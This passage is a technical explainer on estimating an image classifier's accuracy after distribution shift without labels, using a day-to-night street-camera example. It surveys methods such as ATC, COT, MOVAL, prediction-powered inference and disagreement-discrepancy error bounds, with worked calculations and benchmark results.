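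Guillory and colleagues also tuned DoC by fitting a line to labelled test sets from other shifts. Garg and colleagues fitted such a line on familiar kinds and applied it to unseen kinds in Living-17. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a fitted line.

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple two-class model, where a linear classifier uses one reliable cue and one misleading cue. The estimate stays correct however often the misleading cue points to the wrong class. But if the strongest values of the reliable cue disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy. Darkness could plausibly have this effect, since it weakens the edges that make an object easy to recognise.

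### Patterns across all the answers

Average confidence does not depend on which classes the classifier predicts. Suppose it labels every night crop "pedestrian" with 95% confidence, although only 45% of the daylight crops showed pedestrians. Either pedestrians are far more common in the night crops or the classifier has stopped distinguishing the classes.

Lu and colleagues use this information in confidence optimal transport (COT). They match the classifier's outputs on the night crops to the daylight labels as cheaply as possible, and use half the cost as the estimated error:

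estimated error = ½ · min_π Σ_ij π_ij · ‖s_i − y_j‖₁

Here s_i is the list of probabilities for night crop i, and y_j is a daylight label written as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. π_ij is the share of the matching that pairs s_i with y_j, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For example, the distance between the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the label (1, 0, 0) is 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, which is the classifier's own estimate of its chance of error.

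The matching must use every label in its daylight proportion. Suppose two classes are equally common by day, and the classifier assigns 80% of night crops to the first class and 20% to the second, always with 90% confidence. COT has to match 30% of the crops to the class that the classifier gave a probability of only 10%, at a distance of 0.9 each after halving. The other 70% have a distance of 0.1 each. The estimated error is therefore 34% and the estimated accuracy 66%, while average confidence would give an accuracy of 90%. But if the first class does make up 80% of night crops, the true accuracy could be 90%. COT cannot distinguish a biased classifier from a change in the mix of labels, and it assumes that the mix is unchanged.

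The transport cost of matching an output to a label j, after halving, is 1 − p_j, which is at least 1 minus the confidence. COT's accuracy estimate therefore never exceeds the average confidence. This helps when a network is overconfident, but the network must still be calibrated on daytime images.

On corrupted versions of three standard image sets, COT's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.8, 2.8 and 2.9 points, compared with 4.6, 4.5 and 5.1 for ATC. Lu and colleagues did not test natural shifts. They found that COT works best with at least ten images per class and about 2,000 in total. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, but 2,000 images take only seconds, and larger sets can be split into batches.

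Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, measure the same two properties, confidence and variety, with a single number. They put the probabilities for n images and K classes into a table P with one row per image, and compute its nuclear norm:

score = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, K) · n)

‖P‖_* is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much of the table lies along each of several independent directions. Four extreme cases, each with four classes and many crops, show how the score behaves.

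| Outputs on the night crops | Average confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, with four answers equally often | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain, with two answers equally often | 100% | 0.71 |
| Certain, always with the same answer | 100% | 0.50 |
| 25% for every class on every crop | 25% | 0.25 |

To convert a score into an accuracy, engineers have to make altered copies of the labelled daylight images, measure both score and accuracy on each altered set, and fit a line, because a score of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% accuracy. Deng and colleagues did this with digital corruptions. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the nuclear norm explained about 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.984), while ATC explained about 89% and DoC about 87%. The confidence methods did particularly badly on a ConvNeXt tested on corrupted ImageNet, where R² was 0.41 for ATC and 0.97 for the nuclear norm.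 These figures measure how well a line fits the results and do not give the error of an accuracy estimate.

Variety alone is less useful, because a classifier can give varied answers that are wrong. The entropy of the average output, which measures how evenly the classifier uses its classes, had an R² of only 0.64 on photographs of bird species.

The nuclear norm also becomes less reliable when some true classes are much more common than others. In tests by Deng and colleagues, this happened when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while DoC stayed related to accuracy. In the street example with 45% pedestrians and 10% cyclists, the ratio is 0.22. The tests used a thousand classes, so the cut-off may be different for four classes, but the engineers should still give their altered daylight sets the class mix they expect at night.

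### Whether answers survive small changes

Another signal is stability, also called neighbourhood invariance. The engineers make several slightly altered copies of each night crop, for example by shifting it a few pixels or changing its brightness a little, and run the classifier on all of them:

stability = (copies that receive the most common answer) / (all copies)

If the model labels eight of ten copies "pedestrian" and two "none of these", the stability is 0.8. The engineers then average the stability over the crops and convert that average to an estimated accuracy, using a line fitted to altered daylight sets. They could also use stability instead of confidence as the score in ATC.

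The method assumes that the changes don't alter an image's correct label, and that predictions that vary between copies are wrong about as often at night as by day. A fixed street camera could supply natural copies, because two successive frames of a parked car show the same object with different sensor noise. The method misses errors that stay the same across copies. If the classifier has learned to label every dark upright shape a pedestrian, it will give a parking meter that label in all ten copies.

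*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy under Varying Testing Environments?* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) uses a related signal, how well a network recognises which way an image has been rotated. The engineers already know the right answers, because they rotated the images, but they have to train the network for this extra task.

### Learning accuracy from many altered test sets

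Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treated each dataset as a single example and the network's accuracy on it as the value to predict. They started from a set of labelled images that the network had not trained on and made between 1,600 and 3,000 altered versions of it. For each version, they replaced the backgrounds with pieces of other photographs and applied three changes from a list of six that included brightness, colour and rotation. The altered images kept their original labels, so Deng and Zheng could measure the network's accuracy on every version.

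They then measured how far each altered set was from the training set, using the Fréchet distance between the network's internal features:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 by day, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at night, the distance is 16 + 2.25 = 18.25.

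Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to this relation and also trained a small neural network whose inputs were the distance, the averages and a summary of the variation. They tested both on real datasets.

| Real test set | True accuracy | Line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
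| Postal digits (USPS) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line's error on Caltech shows that distance alone can mislead. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, so they are unlike the cluttered training photographs but easy to classify. The neural network could correct for this by using other features of the set, but it needed many more altered sets to learn from than the line, for which 50 were enough.

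The method assumes that the altered sets cover the real change. An engineer could include sets darkened with the camera simulation used for DarkQA, which would be closer to night than Deng and Zheng's brightness changes. If the real night crops still had a larger distance than every altered set, the estimate would be an extrapolation. Deng and Zheng point out that the regression would return a number even for a test set with entirely different classes.

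### Reweighting the daylight errors

Written for accuracy instead of errors, the reweighting introduced earlier is:

night accuracy = average over daylight images of [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] · 1[f(x) = y]

The last factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier dusk example, the share of dusk crops rises from 2% to 40%, so each dusk image gets a weight of 20 and each full-daylight image a weight of 0.61. These weights give the correct winter accuracy of 85.6%, but the precision now depends on very few images. With 10,000 validation images, only 200 show dusk, and the 95% margin of error grows from 0.4 percentage points to about 2.5.

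The calculation leaves out night images with no daylight counterpart, for which p_s(x) is zero, and the result may not show that they are missing. Suppose 30% of night crops show brightly lit shop fronts that look much like daylight scenes, and the other 70% have no daylight counterpart. If the engineers rescale the weights to average 1, the formula's estimate for all night crops is just the accuracy on the shop fronts.

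Nobody knows p_s or p_t for photographs. A common way to estimate their ratio is to train a second classifier to tell night images from day images. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives image x a probability q(x) of being a night image, the weight is q(x) / (1 − q(x)). Night and day are easy to tell apart, so nearly all daylight images get weights close to zero. One daylight photograph taken in a tunnel might get q = 0.999 and a weight of 999, and the whole estimate would then depend on whether the street classifier labelled that photograph correctly.

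Garg and colleagues also tested a version that groups images by the classifier's confidence instead of their appearance. In the invented example, the classifier is right on 90% of confident daylight crops and 40% of unsure ones. With half of the night crops in each group, the estimate is 65%, which matches DoC here only by coincidence. This version assumes that an answer with a given confidence is right as often at night as by day. The estimate also depends on how wide the groups are. With narrower groups, no daylight crops would fall in the same group as the night crops at 50% confidence, and the missing-data problem would return. This version's average error was 6.5 points on the new ImageNet photographs and 27.0 on the unseen kinds in Living-17.

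### Anchors among the logits

Softmax discards some information. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, for instance. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate the chance of a right answer from the logits directly. They place a set of anchors among the logits of the validation images and give each anchor a height h_j, which can be positive or negative, and a parameter v_j that controls how far its influence reaches:

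P(right | z) = σ( Σ_j h_j · exp(−v_j² · d(z, a_j)²) )

Here z is the list of logits for an image, a_j is the position of anchor j, d is the cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers) and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A total influence of 2 gives an 88% chance of a right answer, and −1 gives 27%. The anchors' positions, heights and reach are learned from the daylight validation set, which is labelled. The estimated night accuracy is the average of these chances over the night images. If an image is too far from every anchor, the method uses the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for four classes.

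The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Shift | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with digital corruptions | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.4 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from different sources | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA did best where the other methods failed badly, and its error stayed below 10 points on every image and text dataset tested. ATC was more accurate on the milder shifts. A second version of ALSA uses a different influence curve, and on CIFAR-10.2 the two versions had errors of 4.2 and 0.6 points. An engineer without night labels couldn't be sure which version to choose.

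It is less clear why ALSA works. Liu and colleagues argue that softmax loses useful information about the size of the logits, but cosine distance ignores size too. The logits (2, 1) and (20, 10) point in the same direction, so ALSA gives both the same chance of being right, although their softmax confidences are 73% and almost 100%. The gain may instead come from treating classes and regions separately.

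### Help from a foundation model

Every method so far relies on the outputs of the classifier under test, which may be biased at night. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second opinion from a broadly trained foundation model, either CLIP or the similar SigLIP. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. Run both models on the night images, and choose the temperature for the foundation model that brings its probabilities closest to the classifier's overall.
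2. Average the two lists of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products to get a score for the image.
4. Set a threshold on the daylight validation set as in ATC, and count the night images above it.

Suppose the classifier gives a dark shape 60% for "pedestrian" and 40% for "none of these", while CLIP gives 10% and 90%. The weights are 0.4 for the classifier and 0.6 for CLIP, so the weighted average is 30% and 70%, and the score is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. If CLIP had given 90% for "pedestrian" instead, the score would be 0.56. A threshold of 0.5 would count the classifier's answer as wrong in the first case and right in the second.

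Across 18 test groups, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for a version of COT with a threshold. It was the most accurate method on six of the groups. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for DoC.

A control experiment suggests that information from CLIP accounts for only part of this result. When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.3 points. With SigLIP, the learned temperature produced a larger error than a fixed one (7.3 points against 5.7).

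Still, a foundation model can add information that daylight labels lack. If CLIP was trained on many images of parking meters in the dark, it may recognise the ones at the kerb that the classifier mislabels as pedestrians. If CLIP makes the same mistake, the accuracy estimate will be too high, so the engineers should first check CLIP on a few labelled night crops.

### A separate correction for each class

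Using one temperature, confidence gap or threshold for all classes can hide errors in confidence that partly cancel across classes by day. Suppose that by day a classifier answers "pedestrian" 900 times, with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and "cyclist" 100 times, with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its average confidence is 2.5 points higher than its accuracy. At night it gives each answer 500 times with the same confidences, so its average confidence is 77.5%, and DoC subtracts the 2.5 points to estimate 75% accuracy. Correcting each class separately would subtract 5 points from the confidence of "pedestrian" answers and add 20 to that of "cyclist" answers. The estimate would then be 85%, which is correct if each kind of answer is as reliable at night as by day.

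Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) built a tool called MOVAL based on this idea, described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. It fits the temperature, gap or threshold separately for each predicted class, and can average the results of three estimators. They tested it on photographs with uneven class sizes and on medical images, including photographs of skin lesions from seven collections not used to train the classifier. In the classification tests, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and the averaged version had an error of 3.1, against 4.9 for the best existing method. The three estimators in the average differ from task to task, so a new user has to choose them.

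MOVAL also estimates measures that matter more than accuracy when one class is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds, precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, and the F1 score combines the two. These estimates were much less accurate than MOVAL's estimates of accuracy, with an average error of 14.8 points for F1 and 24.1 for precision. The best existing methods had errors of 20.6 and 27.3. When the test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most decisions.

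The corrections come from the original source and may not fit the new one. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims mainly to changes in how the images were taken, such as a new scanner, and recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample when the shift is more severe.

### Segmentation and detection

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so engineers can treat each pixel as a small classification. Accuracy over pixels is a poor measure, because a model that labels an entire street scene "background" may be right on 99% of them. MOVAL instead estimates the F1 score for each class in each image and averages over images:

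estimated F1 = 2 · Σ_i m_i p_i / (Σ_i m_i + Σ_i p_i)

Here m_i is 1 if the model assigns pixel i to the class and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the corrected probability that the pixel belongs to the class. Suppose the model marks 100 pixels as "pedestrian" with an average probability of 80%, and the "pedestrian" probabilities of all other pixels add up to 20. The estimated F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100), or 80%.

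On heart scans analysed slice by slice, this approach had an average error of 3.4 points, against 7.1 for the best existing method. On three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain, the error was 7.7 points, against 16.1. The estimates became stable with as few as 12 labelled slices or six labelled volumes from the original source. Many of the shifts were artificial changes to existing scans, but the tests also included images from other hospitals and scanners.

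Accuracy is harder to estimate for a detector, which draws boxes around objects and attaches a confidence to each box. Methods such as ATC and DoC could estimate the share of boxes that are right, but an object without a box has no confidence to use. If ten pedestrians cross a dark street and the detector finds four of them with 90% confidence, its confidences suggest that 90% of the boxes are right but don't reflect the six people it missed. Engineers could look at weaker candidate boxes that the detector normally discards, or check whether a pedestrian disappears for a few frames of video and then returns. Neither helps with a person the detector never picks up, even weakly. Deng and Zheng left detection as an open problem for their method, because features averaged over a whole image may not describe the objects in it. The error figures above come from classification and segmentation,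 so they are not evidence that the same methods would work for detection.

### Requirements, costs and assumptions

All the methods in the table use the trained model, labelled daylight images and unlabelled night images. The second column lists anything else each one needs.

| Method | Also needs | Main cost | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Nothing | One run over each set | Confident errors and unsure successes still balance at night |
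| DoC | Nothing | One run over each set | Overconfidence is the same at night as by day |
| COT | About 2,000 night images, and at least ten per class | Matching time grows with the cube of the number of images | The mix of labels is unchanged, and outputs stay calibrated |
| Nuclear norm | Altered, labelled daylight sets to convert the score | Many runs over altered sets | The fitted line holds at night, and classes are not too uneven |
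| Stability | Changes that preserve the label, and altered sets for conversion | Several runs per image | Wrong answers are fragile |
| Regression on dataset distance | Tens to thousands of altered, labelled sets | Making the sets and running the model on them | The altered sets cover the real change |
| Reweighting by image | An estimate of how common each image is by day and at night | Training a day-or-night classifier | Labels follow the same rule, and every kind of night image occurs by day |
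| Reweighting by confidence | A choice of confidence groups | One run over each set | Answers with the same confidence are right equally often by day and at night |
| ALSA | Enough validation images to place the anchors | Training the anchors | A region of logits is as reliable at night as by day |
| FRAP | A foundation model that covers the same classes | Running a second, often larger model | The foundation model's mistakes differ from the classifier's |
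| MOVAL | Validation images for each class | Fitting a correction for each class | Each class's correction still fits at night |

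## Checking an estimate before relying on it

A method's performance on other shifts can help show whether to trust its estimate of night accuracy. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared ten estimators on 29 OOD test sets, 27 of images and two of text, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they scored a pool of models with each estimator, without using the labels, and computed the rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies. They called an estimator effective on a test set if the correlation was above 0.7.

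### How ten estimators did on 29 test sets

The table gives results for the four estimators that did best overall, and shows how many out of ten were effective. "COT with threshold" is a variant of confidence optimal transport that applies a threshold to the matching costs.

| Test set | ATC | Stability | Agreement | COT with threshold | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (digital corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
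| NICO++ (objects in new settings) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ObjectNet (odd viewpoints) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C (digital corruptions) | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds shown on land) | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
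| TerraInc (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |

NICO++ is encouraging for the city because one of its six settings is "dim". But Yu and colleagues held out two settings at a time and averaged the results, so the table has no separate figure for dim photographs. The wildlife cameras are closer to a street camera in another way, because they are also fixed and record one place. No estimator was effective on either wildlife set.

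Yu and colleagues found only two estimators effective on a corrupted set of smaller ImageNet pictures, but nine effective on NICO++, which contains real photographs. They suggest that NICO++ is easier because its new settings mostly change the images rather than the labelling rule. These results do not fully fit their conclusion that current estimators work on digital corruptions but not on complex natural shifts.

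The researchers attribute the worst results to overconfidence caused by misleading cues. In CelebA, for example, networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence because they have learned to link blond hair with women. To check this explanation, the researchers tested five estimators on one category at a time from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each category is also a subgroup but lacks a strong misleading cue, and the average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because PACS differs from CelebA in many other ways.

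Another reason COT failed on these subgroups is that it assumes the test set has the same mix of labels as the training data. Every image in the Waterbirds test set shows a waterbird, so COT rates a model that correctly answers "waterbird" every time below one that gets many of the images wrong. Its correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, which means it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

Even a correlation of 1 does not show that an estimated accuracy is right. If three models are 60%, 50% and 40% accurate and an estimator returns 90%, 85% and 80%, the correlation is 1 but every estimate is at least 30 points too high. A city with a single classifier has no models to rank, so it needs the estimate itself to be accurate. Correlation can also be a poor guide to how well an estimator ranks the best candidates. In one test on NICO++, ATC had a correlation of 0.95 over the whole pool of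 models but only 0.46 among the ten that it ranked highest.

The averages that Yu and colleagues report for each test set also need care, because they include a score called meta-distribution energy, which fell as accuracy rose on 23 of the 29 sets. Leaving it out raises the average for NICO++ from 0.71 to 0.87. Reversing the score's sign would not make it safe to use, because it rose with accuracy on the other six sets, and an engineer without labels couldn't tell whether it would rise or fall with accuracy on the night crops.

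### Back-testing on conditions with labels

The engineers can test an estimator on conditions they have labels for. They hide the labels, run the estimator exactly as they would at night, and compare the result with the measured accuracy. Suitable conditions for the street classifier include rain, dusk, an underpass, and a camera that supplied no training images. Digitally darkened daylight crops are easy to add, but the results on CIFAR-10-C show that an estimator can do well on digital changes and still fail elsewhere.

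Here is an invented back-test with 385 labelled crops per condition.

| Condition | Estimated accuracy | Measured accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 91% | 89% | +2 |
| Dusk | 84% | 80% | +4 |
| Underpass | 76% | 67% | +9 |

The measured accuracies have margins of 3 to 5 points, so only the underpass error is clearly more than noise. But all three errors are in the same direction, and they grow as accuracy falls. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found the same pattern across many image datasets, where average confidence, ATC and COT usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. If the same holds here, subtracting the average error of 5 points from the night estimate would not lower it enough.

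Rosenfeld and Garg also tested whether a correction learned on some shifts carries over to others. They scaled or shifted each existing estimator's output until it was cautious enough on all but one of their datasets, then applied the adjusted estimator to the remaining one. The rate of cautious estimates came fairly close to the target but did not reach it.

An estimator that did well in every back-test can still do worse on a new condition. Suppose an engineer back-tests an estimator on nine labeled conditions and then uses it for night. If night were a random draw from the same pool of conditions, each of the ten errors would be equally likely to be the largest, so the night error would have a one in ten chance of exceeding all the others. But night is less like the training data than the labeled conditions are, so the real chance is probably higher.

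The engineers should choose the estimator and its settings before the back-test. If they try ten estimators on three conditions and keep the best, the back-test will overstate its accuracy. One remedy is to set one condition aside and use it only once, for the final choice.

Testing the estimate is also more informative than testing the theory behind it. The usual argument for agreement relies on calibration, but Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models better on cell images (0.98) than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (0.93), even though calibration was much worse on the cell images.

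### Comparing estimates that rest on different assumptions

Running several estimators on the same night crops takes little extra work. In the earlier invented example, ATC gave 50% and difference of confidences gave 65%, so at least one was wrong by 7.5 points or more. A gap like that is a reason to label some crops, and averaging the two figures doesn't resolve it.

Taking a majority vote among the estimators does not work either. The majority was right on the cell images, where stability had a correlation of −0.54 and the other three estimators in the table above were all at about 0.98, but it was wrong on Camelyon17, where COT with a threshold reached 0.67 and ATC, stability and agreement were all at 0.30 or below.

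When the estimates match, the engineers should check that the methods could have disagreed. ATC, stability and agreement can all miss a confident mistake that other networks share, such as classifying the posts in world B as pedestrians. COT might give a lower estimate if "pedestrian" became a much more common answer, but it would give the same lower estimate in world A, where the shapes are people.

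### Separating a change in the scenes from faulty data

The images reaching the classifier can change even when the street doesn't. A lens gets dirty, a firmware update alters the brightness curve, or a camera's feed freezes and keeps delivering the same afternoon frame. Suppose an estimator gives 60% for real night crops and 95% for daylight crops. If a fifth of the supposed night crops come from a frozen daylight feed, the overall estimate rises to 67%, even though the system has become less useful.

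*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction matters for models that work on tables of customer data. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave. It can also fall because a failed database join has filled their records with zeros, even though the customers haven't changed.

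They simulated each cause and estimated the model's F1 score in three ways. Reweighting treats the shift as a change in the customers. Optimal transport treats it as a change in how the data were recorded. Here it is used to pair new records with old ones and carry over the labels. The table shows the average errors in points.

| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
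|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| A failed join | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

When the assumption about the cause was wrong, both methods did worse than making no correction at all.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce each known fault on old, labelled data, then reweight those data to match the new customers, using only columns that the fault did not affect. They run the model on the result and score it against the old labels. With missing data in the subscriber example, their F1 estimates were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 15.7 for optimal transport. The errors shrank further as they identified more of the faults. But they introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed the faults were already known. In a simulated twelve-week run, the method also missed a sharp drop in performance when the number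 of people leaving nearly doubled in a week.

Nobody has shown that this works for images, but part of it is easy to apply to them. If the cameras log their firmware version, exposure and time stamp, the engineers can discard frozen frames and run the labelled daylight crops through the new firmware's processing to measure its effect. The reweighting step helps less, because daylight crops include no dark streets, however they are weighted. Once the engineers know the cause, they can also choose the right repair, such as cleaning a dirty lens or retraining a classifier that fails in real darkness.

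### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

Of these checks, only labelling a small random sample of night crops measures the night error directly. The engineers can also use the labels to correct the estimate rather than discard it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) introduced this correction method.

Suppose an estimator assigns each of 10,000 unlabelled night crops a probability that the classifier's answer is right. Half get 90% and half get 40%, so the estimated accuracy is 65%. The engineers then draw another 200 night crops at random and label them.

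| | Crops | Right, according to the estimator | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident crops | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Unsure crops | 100 | 40 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 130 (65%) | 106 (53%) |

The estimator was 12 points too high on the labelled crops, so the corrected accuracy is 65% − 12% = 53%. In general, if z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and g is the estimator's chance for that crop,

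corrected accuracy = (average g over unlabelled crops) + (average of z − g over labelled crops).

The 95% margin of error for N unlabelled and n labelled crops is

1.96 · √(Var(g)/N + Var(z − g)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.0625/10,000 + 0.157/200), or about 5.5 points.

The 200 labels alone would also give 53%, but with a margin of about 6.9 points. The uncorrected 65% comes from 10,000 crops, so its margin would be only half a point, but it would be wrong by 12 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes several demonstrations on real data, and in all of them the interval computed by treating predictions as true labels missed the true value.

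The margin narrows because the correction compensates for an unlucky sample. Suppose the 200 crops had included 110 confident ones, with 92 right, and 90 unsure ones, with 20 right. The labels alone would have given an accuracy of 56%. The estimator's average on those crops would have been 67.5%, so the correction would have been −11.5 points and the corrected accuracy 53.5%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the estimator reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. In the example, R² is about 0.39, and reaching the same margin without the estimator would take about 315 labels. The formulas become less reliable below 20 labels.

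This saving requires a separate score for each crop. Methods that return one figure for the whole set, such as regression on dataset distance, give every crop the same g. The labels still correct the figure, but z − g varies as much as z, so the margin stays at 6.9 points. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the same method for evaluating AI models' answers, with an automatic rater's score in place of g. The gain also depends on how closely that score matches the expert's label.

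A bad enough estimator can widen the interval. To prevent this, the general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies g by a weight λ in both places it occurs. Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the formula above. For any fixed λ, the result is right on average even if the estimator is biased, and with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone.

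*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations with 200 labels. An ideal predictor shortened the interval from 1.15 to 0.45, while a poor one lengthened it to 1.22. A predictor fitted to the same 200 labels used for the correction gave short intervals, but they contained the true value only 87% of the time instead of 95%. Cross-fitting, which corrects each label with a predictor fitted to other labels, raised this to 94%. The engineers should likewise avoid using the same 200 crops both to tune the confidence threshold and to correct the result.

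The crops also have to be a random sample of the night stream. If the engineers label only the crops that look interesting, the 12-point error applies only to those crops. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a way to label informative items more often and still get valid intervals. This works if each item's chance of selection is known, so that a crop with twice the usual chance gets half the usual weight. Crops from the same clip need the care described earlier, because the formulas assume independent images. The 53% applies only to the nights sampled, so the engineers will need new labels when it first snows.

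### What an error bound can promise

If the engineers can't get any night labels, they may prefer a limit on the error to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg propose one based on a second classifier, which they call a critic. The critic is trained to agree with the street classifier by day and to disagree with it at night as often as possible. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

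Δ(h, h′) = (share of night crops on which h and h′ differ) − (share of daylight crops on which they differ).

Here h is the street classifier and h′ is the critic. If h′ were the true labelling rule, the two shares would be the classifier's error rates at night and by day, so

night error = daylight error + Δ(h, true rule).

Nobody knows the true rule at night. But the true rule was not designed to make this classifier fail, whereas the critic was. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

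night error ≤ daylight error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of daylight and night crops used to evaluate the bound, and the discrepancy is measured on those crops.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of daylight crops, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of daylight crops and 48% of night crops. With 10,000 of each and δ = 1%, the last term is 3.4 points. The night error is then at most 5 + (48 − 3) + 3.4 = 53.4%, so accuracy is at least about 47%. With only 68 night crops, as in Rosenfeld and Garg's smallest test, the last term would exceed 18 points.

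The bound is only useful if the critic is restricted. An unrestricted critic could usually agree with the classifier on every daylight crop and disagree on every night crop, which would put the bound close to 100% error. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its logits. If the network represents the dark shapes at the kerb differently from daylight pedestrians, a linear critic can relabel all 400, and the bound covers the posts in world B. If it represents them identically, no such critic can separate the two, and the bound may be too low.

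The assumption also can't be checked without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself. Their argument for it is empirical, based on 11 image benchmarks. The table excludes networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, and "valid" means the true error did not exceed the predicted error.

| Method | Average error, points | Share of predictions that were valid |
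|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% |
| Bound, critic uses features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound, critic uses logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC and COT were closer to the truth on average, but they were too optimistic about 70% of the time or more. The bound was almost always valid, but it was typically 15 or 28 points too pessimistic.

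Domain-adversarial methods train a network so that an image's source cannot be identified from its features. This makes it hard for the critic to agree with the classifier on daytime images and disagree with it on nighttime ones. For these networks, the version that uses logits was valid only 75% of the time, so the city should not rely on it for a classifier adapted to night in this way.

Training the critic is a second weak point, because a critic that misses the largest disagreement produces a bound that looks reassuringly tight. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, minimising the training loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can fail to maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. The loss compares the critic's score for the classifier's answer with the average of its scores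 for the other classes. Suppose the classifier answers "pedestrian", and the critic's logits are 2 for "pedestrian", 5 for "none of these" and −1 for each of the other two classes. The critic already disagrees, but the other three logits average only 1, so the loss still penalises it heavily.

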